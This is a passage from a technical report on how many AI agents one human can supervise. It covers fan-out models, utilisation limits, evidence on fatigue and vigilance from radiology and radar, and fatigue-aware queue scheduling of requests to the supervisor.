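| 6 | 5.4 | 88% | 3.5 | 2.4 |

A team passes if the fan-out in the last column is at least as large as the team. A team of three passes but a team of four does not, so the limit is again three agents. If the developer sometimes fails to notice a request, the waits are longer and the limit may be lower.

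The table also shows why researchers disagree about whether fan-out is too high or too low. Each extra agent, even the sixth, still increases the amount of work done, although by then the average wait for an answer is longer than the time taken to give it. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports from mathematical analysis and simulation that the maximum team is always at least as large as the simple fan-out estimate. That makes sense if the goal is to get the most work done and an idle robot does little harm. An aircraft that waits may fly into a threat area, so its operator needs a smaller team. For coding agents, the right number depends on whether a stopped session merely finishes later or also delays other people.

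### What the supervisor believes an agent can do

Olsen and Wood's users intervened early because they did not trust the robots, so neglect time depended on more than the robots' abilities. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with a new model that separates how long a robot can operate by itself from how long the human estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the fan-out people achieve falls further below that limit as the gap between the estimate and the ability grows. In their study, the new model was more accurate than the two most common older models, both of which overestimated fan-out.

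Suppose the developer in the running example checks on each agent after 7 minutes, although the agent could work for 12. If each check takes 3 minutes, the simple formula gives 7/3 + 1 = 3.3, so the developer can supervise three agents instead of five. Agents that could work for 20 minutes would not raise that number if the developer still checked on them after 7.

Too much trust, by contrast, lets problems go unnoticed. A developer who expects an agent to work for 20 minutes, and checks on it only then, may find that it has been stuck for 8 minutes. An alert would prevent this if the developer noticed it, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working without sending one.

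*A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) reports three experiments in which the new model predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older ones. Perkins concludes that the match between the robots' abilities and the way people distribute their attention, not autonomy alone, determines fan-out. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirms the improvement in a different simulated setting. It also reports that the new model keeps its upper limit after a correction for measurement error, while the older models have no such limit.

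Perkins also extends the model to commands that direct a whole group of robots. Group commands let one person supervise a larger team but make it harder to see what each robot is doing and to correct it individually.

### The 70% limit

Another way to choose the number of agents is to limit *utilisation*, the share of time the supervisor is busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each agent in the running example needs 20% of the developer's time. Three agents need 60% and four need 80%, so the 70% limit also allows three.

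Four agents would need 80% of the developer's time if they never had to wait. In the queueing model, they keep the developer busy only 69% of the time, because a stopped agent sends no new requests. The studies behind the limit measured how busy people actually were, and by that measure four agents would fall just within it. A manager who checks only the developer's busy time could mistake long waits for spare capacity. Basing the limit on the time the agents need avoids this mistake.

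Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011), in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, review the evidence for the figure. They trace it to Schmidt's 1978 queueing study of air traffic controllers, in which the average delay rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. But delays would rise like this even if the controllers never got tired or made mistakes. In a simple queue where requests arrive at random, whatever the backlog, the average wait is

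interaction time × U / (1 − U),

where U is utilisation. With 3-minute requests, the wait is 4.5 minutes at 60% utilisation, 7 at 70%, 12 at 80% and 27 at 90%. The curve gets steadily steeper, and nothing special happens at 70%.

Lee and colleagues also cite two later studies led by Cummings that found the same 70% limit. In one, people redirected cruise missiles, and in the other they supervised drones with the help of planning software. The missile study is better evidence of a human limit than a queueing delay is, because the operators' own performance got worse. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) found that vehicles waited longer for attention when the operator was busier, and that adding this relationship to a simulation made its predictions more accurate.

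Lee and colleagues found that the probability of an error rose in a straight line with utilisation, with no threshold. It was about 28% at the lowest level tested, 33% at 70% utilisation and 36% at 90%. Their 28 participants, recruited from a university, set the speeds of incoming aircraft to prevent collisions, alternating between work and short breaks. Errors did not build up from one work period to the next, but no trial lasted longer than 20 minutes. Utilisation always rose during a work period, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of being busy from the effect of time since the last break.

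The 70% limit is therefore best treated as a rule of thumb that leaves room for several requests to arrive at once. In the running example, its exact value matters little, because any limit from 60% to just under 80% allows three agents.

Supervising too few agents can also cause problems. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people each watched between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles and decided which ones needed a separate remote operator. They did best with five to seven vehicles and could cope with nine for short periods. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called in the remote operator unnecessarily. Participants never had to solve the vehicles' problems themselves, so these numbers don't apply to a developer who watches the agents and also answers their questions.

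### What one number leaves out

An estimate of how many agents one person can supervise applies to only one kind of work. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, experienced operators could each supervise up to 15 drones efficiently when their only task was to monitor the condition of the aircraft. The researchers needed a separate study to find out how many drones one person could manage while also controlling the mission and the onboard equipment.

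Teams that mix different kinds of agents need a different test. Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. Suppose the developer has two of the usual coding agents and a third that works for 40 minutes and then needs a 15-minute review. The three agents together need about 67% of the developer's time, which is below the 70% limit. But the review takes longer than the 12 minutes for which the usual agents can work alone, so both of them may be idle before the review ends. The team therefore fails the test unless the developer can interrupt the review.

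The formulas also assume that agents work independently. Crandall and colleagues used measurements from 13 people to predict how quickly 24 others would complete a task with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with robots that needed frequent instructions, people finished much sooner than predicted. Any robot could collect any goal, so the participants stationed the robots in different areas, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the rest.

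Dependence between agents can also reduce how many are useful. Olsen and Wood found that robots starting in the same corner crowded one another, and that fewer robots could contribute as fewer targets remained. With coding agents, one answer may settle a question for two sessions, but if one session needs code from the other, a single missed request can stop both.

An average also doesn't show how capacity varies within a day. Suppose the developer takes 2 minutes per request in the morning and 4 in the afternoon. The average is still 3 minutes, so the simple formula gives five agents. Applied to each period separately, it gives seven in the morning and four in the afternoon. A developer who runs five agents all day has time to spare in the morning, but in the afternoon their requests take up 125% of the developer's available time.

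If the supervisor slows down because of the number of agents, interaction time depends on the answer that the formula is supposed to give. For a team of N agents, the condition becomes

N ≤ neglect time / interaction time(N) + 1.

Suppose the developer needs 3 minutes per request with one agent and half a minute more for each additional agent. With three agents, a request takes 4 minutes and the limit is 12/4 + 1 = 4, so the developer can supervise all three. With four agents, a request takes 4.5 minutes and the limit drops to 3.7, so the developer can't supervise all four, even before waiting time is counted.

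## Choosing a function for attention that varies

In the last example, each additional agent made the developer half a minute slower per request. That was a guess about how attention varies, and a different guess would give a different limit on team size. To improve on it, a modeller has to decide what attention depends on, which could be the current load, the work done since the last break, the time of day or the surroundings. The modeller then has to choose the shape of the relationship.

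A straight line is the simplest shape, needing only a starting level and a slope. It fits the air traffic data of Lee and colleagues, whose participants made steadily more errors as they got busier. Turan's model of escalation also uses a line. But a line cannot represent a supervisor who does badly with too little work, or one who works well for two hours and then quickly gets worse.

### Too little work and too much

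An inverted U puts the best performance at a moderate load and the worst at both extremes. Modellers usually justify it with the Yerkes-Dodson law, named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson. In an experiment published in 1908, they trained mice to enter a white box rather than a black one and gave them an electric shock for each wrong choice. When the boxes were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks made the mice learn faster. When the boxes were harder to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with intermediate shocks, and the best strength was lower for the hardest version.

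This is weak support for a claim about mental work, because Yerkes and Dodson measured how fast a handful of mice learned a habit, and they varied the shocks used as punishment rather than workload. Karl Halvor Teigen's 1994 history of the law traces how later writers replaced shock with motivation, arousal, anxiety or stress, and replaced learning with performance in general. Martin Corbett argued in 2015 that the law's use in advice about work stress had become folklore. The law is also hard to refute, because unless a researcher measures arousal independently and fixes the peak in advance, any fall in performance can be attributed to too much arousal or too little.

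Models of supervision add a further step by treating workload as a measure of arousal. Srivastava, Surana and colleagues (2013), in *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance*, measure workload by utilisation, u, which changes according to

du/dt = (b − u) / τ.

Here b is 1 while the operator is busy and 0 while the operator is idle, and τ determines how quickly old work stops counting towards utilisation. If τ is 30 minutes, an operator who starts fresh and works for half an hour without a pause reaches a utilisation of 63%. In this model, utilisation affects only the delay before the operator starts on a task, not the time taken to decide. The delay is longest when the operator has been very busy or nearly idle. Srivastava and colleagues cite an experiment in which reaction time followed such a U shape, but accuracy may not follow the same curve.

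Jo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams*, apply the inverted U to performance as a whole. They write it as a bell curve, which in a shortened notation is

P(S) = P_max × exp(−(S − μ)² / 2σ²).

S is the operator's measured mental load, μ is the load at which performance peaks, and σ sets how quickly performance falls on either side. The curve is symmetrical and drops towards zero, which can make performance at low load unrealistically poor. Suppose a modeller used it for accuracy, with a peak of 95% at a load of 60% and a σ of 30 percentage points. A supervisor with nothing to do would be right only 13% of the time. Adding a minimum level, or using a different curve on each side of the peak, avoids this.

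The evidence that both extremes of workload are harmful is better than the evidence for any particular curve between them. In *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, Hussein and Abbass (2018) conclude from earlier studies that people perform worse when their workload is very low or very high. With very little to do, supervisors become observers and lose much of their ability to step in when something fails. In the experiment with self-driving vehicles, people likewise did best with a moderate number of vehicles.

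A system that uses an inverted U needs to measure load as well as performance, because the same performance occurs at two loads. Jo and colleagues point out that a system cannot tell from a drop in performance alone whether the person needs less work or more.

### Decline with accumulated work

Utilisation has a short memory. With a τ of 30 minutes, someone who has been 60% busy for eight hours has almost the same utilisation as someone who has been 60% busy for two. A *fatigue curve* depends instead on how much work the person has already done. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give one for simulated experts who share a stream of images with an AI classifier. Their method, FALCON, uses the expert's workload in deciding who labels each image. Accuracy first rises during a warm-up and then declines:

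w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (ρ / ρ̂L)², while ρ ≤ ρ̂L,

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − ρ̄L)]), after that.

The symbols have these meanings, with the values from the first of three examples in brackets:

- ρ is the number of tasks the expert has handled so far in the session. Tasks that the AI handles do not count.
- L is the length of the session, counting the tasks of both the expert and the AI.
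- w₀ is the expert's accuracy at the start (0.9).
- w_peak is the highest accuracy (1.0).
- w_base is the level towards which accuracy falls (0.7).
- ρ̂ is the point where accuracy peaks, as a fraction of L (0.05).
- ρ̄ is the midpoint of the decline, as a fraction of L (0.375).
- k is the steepness of the decline (0.1).

In a session of 100 tasks, accuracy therefore climbs from 0.90 to 1.00 over the first five. The warm-up is quadratic, so most of the gain comes in its last few tasks. The decline follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls slowly at first, fastest around task 37 or 38, and slowly again near the bottom. After 20 tasks, k(ρ − ρ̄L) is 0.1 × (20 − 37.5) = −1.75, and the exponential of −1.75 is 0.17, so accuracy is 0.7 + 0.3/1.17 = 0.96. The other two examples give different patterns:

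| Tasks handled | First example | Second example | Third example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 38 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The third expert is the least accurate of the three after 20 tasks and the most accurate after 38. A system that ranked the experts by their accuracy early in the session would send later cases to the wrong person.

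In the running example, five agents send the developer about 16 requests an hour, so 38 requests take just under two and a half hours. If the developer followed the first curve, accuracy would fall below 0.75 after 54 requests. From then on, the agent with the database migration would do better alone, since it succeeds 75% of the time without help. The agent writing tests succeeds 70% of the time alone, and the developer's accuracy never falls below 0.70, so the tests would always gain from help, if only slightly. Whether to ask for help with the tests therefore depends entirely on w_base, which is hard to estimate because it requires data from people who are already very tired.

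The formula also sets both turning points as fractions of L, so a longer planned session delays fatigue. With the first set of parameters and a session of 200 tasks, the expert's accuracy after 38 tasks is 0.99 instead of 0.85, although the expert has done the same work. A modeller comparing a four-hour shift with an eight-hour one should fix the turning points as numbers of tasks.

Zhang and colleagues take the shapes from research on mental fatigue, but their experts are simulated to follow the curve, so their experiments do not test whether real people follow it. The curve also gives the same accuracy for easy and hard cases. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) simulate experts with the same limitation in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, but note that the effects of fatigue may depend on how difficult a case is.

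### Whether people get worse as they go on

Psychologists call a decline in detection during a long watch the *vigilance decrement*. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. In experiments published in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Many later laboratory experiments found similar declines, and European rules limit continuous viewing by airport baggage screeners partly for this reason.

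Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no decrement in ordinary clinical work. They used records from a trial in the English breast screening programme, in which 360 experts examined mammograms from more than a million women. The share of cancers that the experts detected did not change over 200 cases read without a break of at least 20 minutes, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, and nearly all of the avoided recalls would have been false alarms. Their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

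Because this was not an experiment on fatigue, the cases late in a session might have been easier than the early ones. But in one half of the trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women and worked faster as they went on, even though one expert's last cases were the other's first.

Results from Norway are less reassuring. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. Sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader detects, fell from 88.6% at the 10th case in a batch to 85.9% at the 150th and 82.4% at the 300th. Specificity, the share of healthy women a reader correctly clears, rose from 94.8% to 95.9% and then 96.8%. The Norwegian study could count a cancer as missed only if the second reader caught it, while the English records also included cancers that appeared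 within three years of screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues add that radiologists in Norway may have put difficult cases aside for later, which would distort the comparison.

In both countries, readers became faster and less likely to recall a woman. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers could still tell cancer from healthy tissue equally well, but required more evidence before recalling a woman. This shift reduces false alarms and can increase misses. How many more cancers a reader misses depends on how cautious the reader was to begin with.

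A single accuracy figure can hide this kind of change. Suppose a supervisor reviews 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. When fresh, the supervisor catches 9 of the 10 and blocks 50 harmless ones, for an accuracy of 94.9%. Later, the supervisor catches only 5 and blocks 20 harmless ones. Accuracy rises to 97.5%, but five harmful actions get through instead of one. When harmful actions are rare, a model of an approval gate needs separate curves for misses and false alarms.

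The difference between radar and mammography also matters for the choice of function. A radar signal disappears, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader is done. The readers in the English study also chose their own pace and breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 baggage screeners whose performance clearly declined with time only when bags arrived at a high rate. A coding agent's question waits until the developer answers it, so a developer who sets the pace may resemble the mammogram readers. A developer who must spot warnings in several scrolling logs is closer to the radar operator.

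Tests outside the clinic give mixed results even within the same profession. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six experiments in which 8 to 22 people read 27 to 100 cases each. According to Backmann and colleagues' summary of such data, sensitivity fell and specificity rose over series of 60 to 100 x-rays or scans, but not over series of 27 to 50 mammograms. The shorter series may have ended before a decline began.

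Some people become much less accurate during a session. Mou and colleagues examined CIFAR-10H, a public dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Eighteen workers' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between their first 100 answers and their second 100, and nine of those workers had passed the dataset's attention checks. Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images were not the cause. However, the eighteen were only 0.7% of all workers, and average accuracy was 94.9%, so a constant would describe nearly everyone well over a session this short and easy. Justifying a fatigue curve requires evidence from longer or harder work.

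The declines also differed in shape. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy for about 20 images and then recovered completely. A third improved at first, declined in the second half and partly recovered. Only the first worker's decline looks much like a sigmoid.

### Telling time of day from accumulated load

Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists at workshops who read test sets of mammograms in which a third of the cases were malignant. Specificity was 82.74% between eight and ten in the morning and 71.70% between ten and noon. It rose to 81.39% in the middle of the afternoon and fell to 73.95% after four o'clock. The radiologists' ability to locate cancers did not change significantly.

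These dips could come from fatigue that builds up in each half of the day and fades over lunch, or from a daily rhythm unrelated to work. The hour alone can't distinguish the two, because it doesn't show how many cases a reader has already done. The workshop readers also raised more false alarms in the late morning, whereas the clinical readers in the English and Norwegian results raised fewer as a batch went on.

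AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* reports on a study of 10,090 body scans read by 32 radiology fellows, who made errors in 2% of daytime readings and 3% of night readings. During night assignments, the error rate rose from 2.5% in the first half to 3.7% in the second. Here too, either the later hour or the work already done could explain the increase.

Time of day and accumulated load may have opposite effects. The Hospitalist describes a study of 97,671 screening mammograms read by 18 radiologists. Allegretto reports in *Time of day may increase odds of DBT recalls* that, when the radiologists in that study read three-dimensional mammograms, the odds of recalling a woman rose by 7% with each additional hour, perhaps because less-experienced readers got tired. If recalls rise with the hour and fall with each case in a batch, records that mix the two effects could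 show no change. But the evidence on time of day is inconsistent. Backmann and colleagues cite a study in which specificity rose over the day, which implies fewer false alarms.

The time of day can also have too little effect to matter. *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting* (Becker, Woo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 35,004 prostate scans read by 26 radiologists and found that the average suspicion score, on a five-point scale, rose by 0.005 points an hour, or 0.05 points over a ten-hour day.

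A modeller can separate the effect of the hour from the effect of the number of requests already answered if the two vary independently in the data. Backmann and colleagues adjusted for the hour and the weekday when they estimated the effect of position in a batch, which is possible because radiologists start batches at different times. But a developer who starts at nine every day and answers 16 requests an hour has always answered about 32 by eleven o'clock, so no statistical method can determine whether a mistake at eleven is due to the hour or to the 32 requests. Starting at a different time on some days, or running three agents instead of five on some days, would allow the modeller to separate the two effects.

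Attention also depends on how long a person has been awake. SAFTE, a fatigue model that Srivastava and colleagues use, separates this effect from the time of day. It represents alertness as a reservoir that drains steadily while a person is awake, and adds a daily rhythm with 24-hour and 12-hour components. With its default values, someone who woke at 10 p.m. is 84% effective at 4 a.m., while someone awake since 6 a.m. the previous day is 67% effective. At 10 a.m., four hours after waking, effectiveness is 95%. Effectiveness here means speed. If a review slowed in proportion to reaction time, which is a large assumption, the 3-minute request would take 3.6 minutes at 84% and 4.5 minutes at 67%.

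SAFTE has no term for the amount of work done. It gives the same effectiveness at four in the morning whether the supervisor has handled sixty reviews or none since midnight. A model of a night shift may therefore need SAFTE for the time of day and the time awake, and a fatigue curve for the number of reviews handled.

### Estimating the supervisor's current state

These functions predict how a typical supervisor's attention changes, but a system can also try to measure an individual supervisor's current state. Jo and colleagues combine two measurements of mental load, one calculated from physiological and behavioural data such as eye movements, the other from a questionnaire. They convert each into predicted performance and weight the two predictions equally, because sensors can malfunction and people can exaggerate their load to get less work. They tried the system with 32 people who monitored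 security cameras.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite laboratory work that estimated mental load with better than 90% accuracy from several body measurements at once. It used body-worn sensors and eye trackers, which Conklin and colleagues rule out for their own setting, a submarine's control room. A modeller also needs to know how many more mistakes a given load causes, and *Fatigue in radiology* notes that very little research links fatigue measurements to detection or error rates.

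Past answers are a more direct guide to accuracy. Mou and colleagues' method, EDA-L2D, uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers when it decides whether to hand over a case, so it does not have to assume a particular shape of decline. A simple version of the idea is a running average,

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest result,

where the latest result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Starting from 0.90, one mistake lowers the estimate to 0.81 and a second brings it to 0.73. A supervisor who is right 90% of the time makes two mistakes in a row about once in every hundred pairs of answers, so the estimate will sometimes drop this far by chance. Giving less weight to the latest result makes false alarms rarer, but the system then takes longer to notice real fatigue.

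A system can also measure the supervisor's accuracy only on the cases it hands over. If it stops handing over cases of any kind, including migrations, once the estimate falls below 0.75, the two unlucky mistakes leave the estimate at 0.73 permanently. The supervisor may be fully recovered an hour later, but the system has no new answers with which to update the estimate. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case just to gather information.

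The answers need checking too. A failed test can reveal a developer's mistake within minutes, but a missed cancer may go undiscovered for years. Mou and colleagues found that late or missing feedback did little harm when an annotator's accuracy changed over time as it had in training, because the system had already learned when accuracy would drop. Feedback was more useful when the drop was unexpected.

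### Capacity set by the surroundings

Conklin and colleagues instead estimate capacity from operating data. Their example is a submarine technician who runs the combat control system and also watches for cyberattacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices. The submarine already records its depth, its manoeuvres and the number of nearby vessels it is tracking, and these determine much of the technician's work.

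Simple rules turn the records into an estimate of load, L(t). (Here L is the load at time t, not the session length in the fatigue curve.) Load is high at periscope depth and low when the submarine is deep. More than 15 tracked vessels or at least three manoeuvres in the past hour also indicate high load, and a torpedo in the water always does. The system then lowers its estimate of the technician's capacity to review alerts as load rises.

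A separate estimate, E(t), represents *exposure*, the likelihood of a genuine cyber incident through current outside connections. Load and exposure can move in opposite directions. During a routine communications window, load is low but exposure is high, so the system should send the technician more alerts. When the submarine is evading a torpedo and has no outside connection, load is high and exposure is low, so minor alerts can wait. When both are high, the decision to send an alert depends on how important it is and whether the crew can reach experts on shore.

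Keeping the estimates separate matters because a system that knew only the technician's load would send fewer alerts whenever the technician was busy, including when an attack was most likely. A software team could make the same distinction. A developer has little time for questions during a product release, but that is also when an agent with access to the live system can do the most damage. A question about a colour scheme should wait until after the release, but a request to delete customer data should reach the developer without delay.

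Attackers may be able to manipulate some inputs to the capacity estimate. Conklin and colleagues exclude the rate at which displays change because someone could trigger changes to make the technician appear overloaded. But they include the volume of alerts, which an attacker could also raise by flooding the system with minor ones.

The design is untested. Conklin and colleagues say that the rules need calibration against recorded data. Their central hypothesis is that data about the surroundings can predict how well people review alerts. The design's main attraction is that most of the data it needs already exist. For a developer, the equivalent data would be calendar entries, open sessions and the time since the last reply, none of which require a sensor.

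### Recovery

The fatigue curve of Zhang and colleagues has no recovery within a session. The count of completed tasks returns to zero only when a new session begins, which represents a night's sleep. They left out recovery to isolate the effect of the system's decisions on fatigue. The curve would be a poor model of a whole working day, because in the model a developer who answered 38 requests before lunch would be just as tired after an hour's rest.

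Attention recovers at very different speeds in other functions. In the utilisation equation, with τ set to 30 minutes, an operator's utilisation drops from 80% to 60% after about nine minutes of idleness. In SAFTE, the reservoir refills only during sleep. A supervisor may well recover at both speeds, quickly from a burst of requests and slowly from a long day.

A modeller can add recovery to the fatigue curve by reducing the task count during breaks, for example by multiplying it by exp(−r/τ) after r minutes of rest. If τ is 60 minutes, an hour's lunch reduces a count of 38 to 14. On the first of Zhang and colleagues' curves, accuracy is then 0.97, compared with 0.85 without recovery. This difference is as large as many of the effects the curve is meant to capture, so a modeller who leaves out recovery could attribute mistakes to the supervisor that a lunch break would have prevented, or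 send too few requests all afternoon.

There is some evidence that attention partly recovers during the working day. Mou and colleagues draw on a study of 117,402 radiology reports that compared trainees' first drafts with the versions approved by senior staff. The similarity between the two fell over each working day but partly recovered around midday, and it recovered less towards the end of the week. Similarity between texts is only a rough guide to accuracy, and Mou and colleagues exaggerated the pattern in their simulations to make the differences between methods visible.

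Breaks can also increase false alarms. In the English screening data, experts recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 3.5% by the 200th case. After a break of 20 minutes or more, the rate rose most of the way back, and the extra recalls were mostly false alarms. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting experts choose when to take breaks instead of imposing them. In a fatigue curve, a break would restore some energy but also bring back part of the warm-up.

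### Differences between people

An average curve may not fit any individual supervisor. In the study of night-time scans, 22 of the 32 fellows had higher error rates at night and the other ten did not. Zhang and colleagues allow for such differences by drawing each simulated expert's parameters at random. In one set of experiments, starting accuracy ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, and the midpoint of the decline falls between a quarter and half of the way through the session. They train the system to cope with the whole range, so it doesn't need a separate curve for each new person. This works only if real supervisors fall within the range.

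The alternative is to fit the curve to each person, but that takes far more checked decisions than a new supervisor has made. A compromise is to begin with the group's average and move towards the individual's own record as it grows:

estimate = (m × group average + number of correct answers) / (m + number of answers).

The number m sets how many answers the group's average counts as. Suppose the average is 0.90, m is 50, and a new supervisor gets 15 of the first 20 requests right. The supervisor's own record is 0.75, but the formula gives 0.86 because 20 answers are few compared with m. If the record is still 0.75 after 200 answers, the estimate falls to 0.78. When supervisors differ more from one another, m should be smaller.

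Such records could also harm the people they describe. An employer could use an hour-by-hour log of someone's mistakes to rank or dismiss staff, and Mou and colleagues recommend using it only to decide who handles a case. A supervisor who expects other uses has a reason to avoid difficult requests, and the log would then overestimate how well that person handles them.

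## Scheduling requests when speed depends on workload

Once a modeller has a function for how the supervisor's speed varies, a scheduler can use it to decide when to show the supervisor each request. The usual model is a queue with one server. In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, the operator is the server, and the robots waiting for help form the queue. The earlier table of waiting times for three to six agents came from this kind of model.

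A standard queue assumes that the time one request takes does not depend on the requests before it. Savla and Frazzoli object in *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators* that a person who handles two unrelated requests back to back may perform differently from one who takes a break in between. Under the standard assumption, a pause while a request is waiting only wastes time, so the best scheduler sends the next request as soon as the supervisor is free. But if continuous work slows the supervisor down, a pause may be worth the lost time.

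### A server that slows down

Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, introduced a queue in which the time per request depends on utilisation, u. Utilisation follows the equation given earlier, du/dt = (b − u)/τ. Starting from u₀, after t minutes it is

- 1 − (1 − u₀) × exp(−t/τ) if the supervisor works throughout,
- u₀ × exp(−t/τ) if the supervisor rests throughout.

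Suppose τ is 10 minutes and utilisation starts at 0.5. Ten minutes of work raise it to 0.82, and ten minutes of rest then lower it to 0.30. If the supervisor had worked for the second ten minutes too, utilisation would have risen only to 0.93, because it rises more slowly as it approaches 1.

For their numerical examples, Savla and Frazzoli use the curve

S(u) = 229u² − 267u + 99,

where S(u) is the number of seconds a request takes if the supervisor starts it at utilisation u. The curve is U-shaped, the counterpart for time of the inverted U for performance. A request takes 99 seconds after a very long rest, 21 seconds at a utilisation of 0.58, and 61 seconds when the supervisor never stops. The curve comes from an earlier experiment, which Savla and Frazzoli describe as only a loose justification for the model.

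Their scheduler follows a threshold rule. It passes on the next request only if the supervisor is free and utilisation is at or below a fixed level. When there is a backlog, the supervisor answers a request, rests until utilisation falls back to the threshold, and answers the next. With τ at 10 minutes, different thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Time to answer (seconds) | Rest afterwards (seconds) | Requests per hour |
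|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 23 | 22 | 81 |
| 0.60 | 21 | 14 | 103 |
| 0.66 | 23 | 11 | 106 |
| 0.80 | 32 | 8 | 91 |
| 0.90 | 44 | 5 | 74 |
| 1.00 (never hold back) | 61 | 0 | 59 |

The best threshold is about 0.66. At that level, the supervisor is idle a third of the time even though requests are waiting, but still answers 80% more requests than they would by working continuously. A scheduler can therefore be right to hold back a request while the supervisor is idle.

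The rule matters most after a burst. Suppose requests arrive every 40 seconds. A supervisor who takes each one immediately can settle at a utilisation of about 0.53 and keep up easily. But if a shared database fails and ten extra requests arrive at once, the supervisor works through them without a break, and utilisation passes 0.80 before the backlog is gone. Above that point, the gaps between requests are too short for utilisation to come down again. Answer times rise towards 61 seconds while requests still arrive every 40, so the queue grows without limit. With a threshold of 0.66, the supervisor would clear the same burst in about 25 minutes.

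The threshold does not have to be exact unless the supervisor is close to the limit. At 90 requests an hour, any threshold between about 0.53 and 0.80 keeps the queue from growing indefinitely. That margin is useful because nobody knows a real supervisor's curve precisely.

### Why no other timing does better

Savla and Frazzoli prove that no other way of timing the requests can sustain a higher arrival rate. They begin with one request. The supervisor starts it at utilisation u, answers it, and rests until utilisation is back at u. This loop takes

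S(u) + τ ln(u′/u),

where u′ = 1 − (1 − u) × exp(−S(u)/τ) is the utilisation at the end of the answer. In the example, the shortest possible loop takes 33.8 seconds.

Over a long period, answering several requests in a row and then taking a long break is no faster than repeating the shortest single-request loop. The rest needed to get from one level of utilisation to a lower one depends only on the two levels, so we can cut the long break into pieces and assign each piece to a request. Any schedule that ends at the utilisation where it began then becomes a set of single-request loops, each at least as long as the shortest possible one. Savla and Frazzoli prove this by induction on the number of requests. A schedule that ends at a different level can save only a limited amount of time, which becomes negligible over a long period.

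If requests arrive faster than one per shortest loop, the queue grows without limit. The threshold rule achieves the highest possible rate because it repeats the shortest loop whenever there is a backlog.

### Conditions on the result

In this proof the requests are identical, arrive at regular intervals and reach the supervisor in order. The scheduler cannot drop or interrupt a request. The curve must be convex and rise steeply enough at high utilisation. If the supervisor's speed were constant, or only improved with use, the best rule would be never to hold back a request. The result concerns only whether the queue stays finite, and Savla and Frazzoli leave the average waiting time to later work.

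The model also assumes that the operator's utilisation at the start of a request sets their speed for the whole request. This matters for a surprising result in Savla and Frazzoli's later paper, that requests of unequal length allow a higher arrival rate than equal requests with the same average length. The result holds because utilisation levels off as it approaches 1, so a request twice as long needs less than twice as much rest. Savla and Frazzoli suggest that equal parts are the worst way to divide a large job. But their most extreme example includes requests that take about 70 minutes, and a person probably would not work at the same speed from the first minute to the last, so the advice is doubtful for long jobs.

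*Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Activity-Dependent Server Performance* (Lin, La and Martins, 2019) relaxes several of these conditions. Requests arrive at random, the server's speed can change during a request, and the curve can have any shape. A threshold rule can still keep up with any arrival rate that any other rule can. The main example is a solar-powered sensor whose battery runs down as it transmits, but the paper says that the server's state could also represent a human operator's fatigue.

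Two schedules can keep up with the same requests but require different amounts of work. On Savla and Frazzoli's curve, a supervisor who starts each request at a utilisation of 0.80 needs 48 minutes of work to answer 90 requests, while one who starts each at 0.53 needs 33 minutes. *Queueing Subject To Action-Dependent Server Performance* (Lin, Martins and La, 2020) gives a method for calculating the smallest share of time the server must work to keep the queue stable, and for finding a schedule that comes as close to that minimum as desired.

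The mathematics is better established than the claim that people behave this way. Frazzoli and Savla (2012), in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, offer evidence from human operators that supports the approach but call it preliminary.

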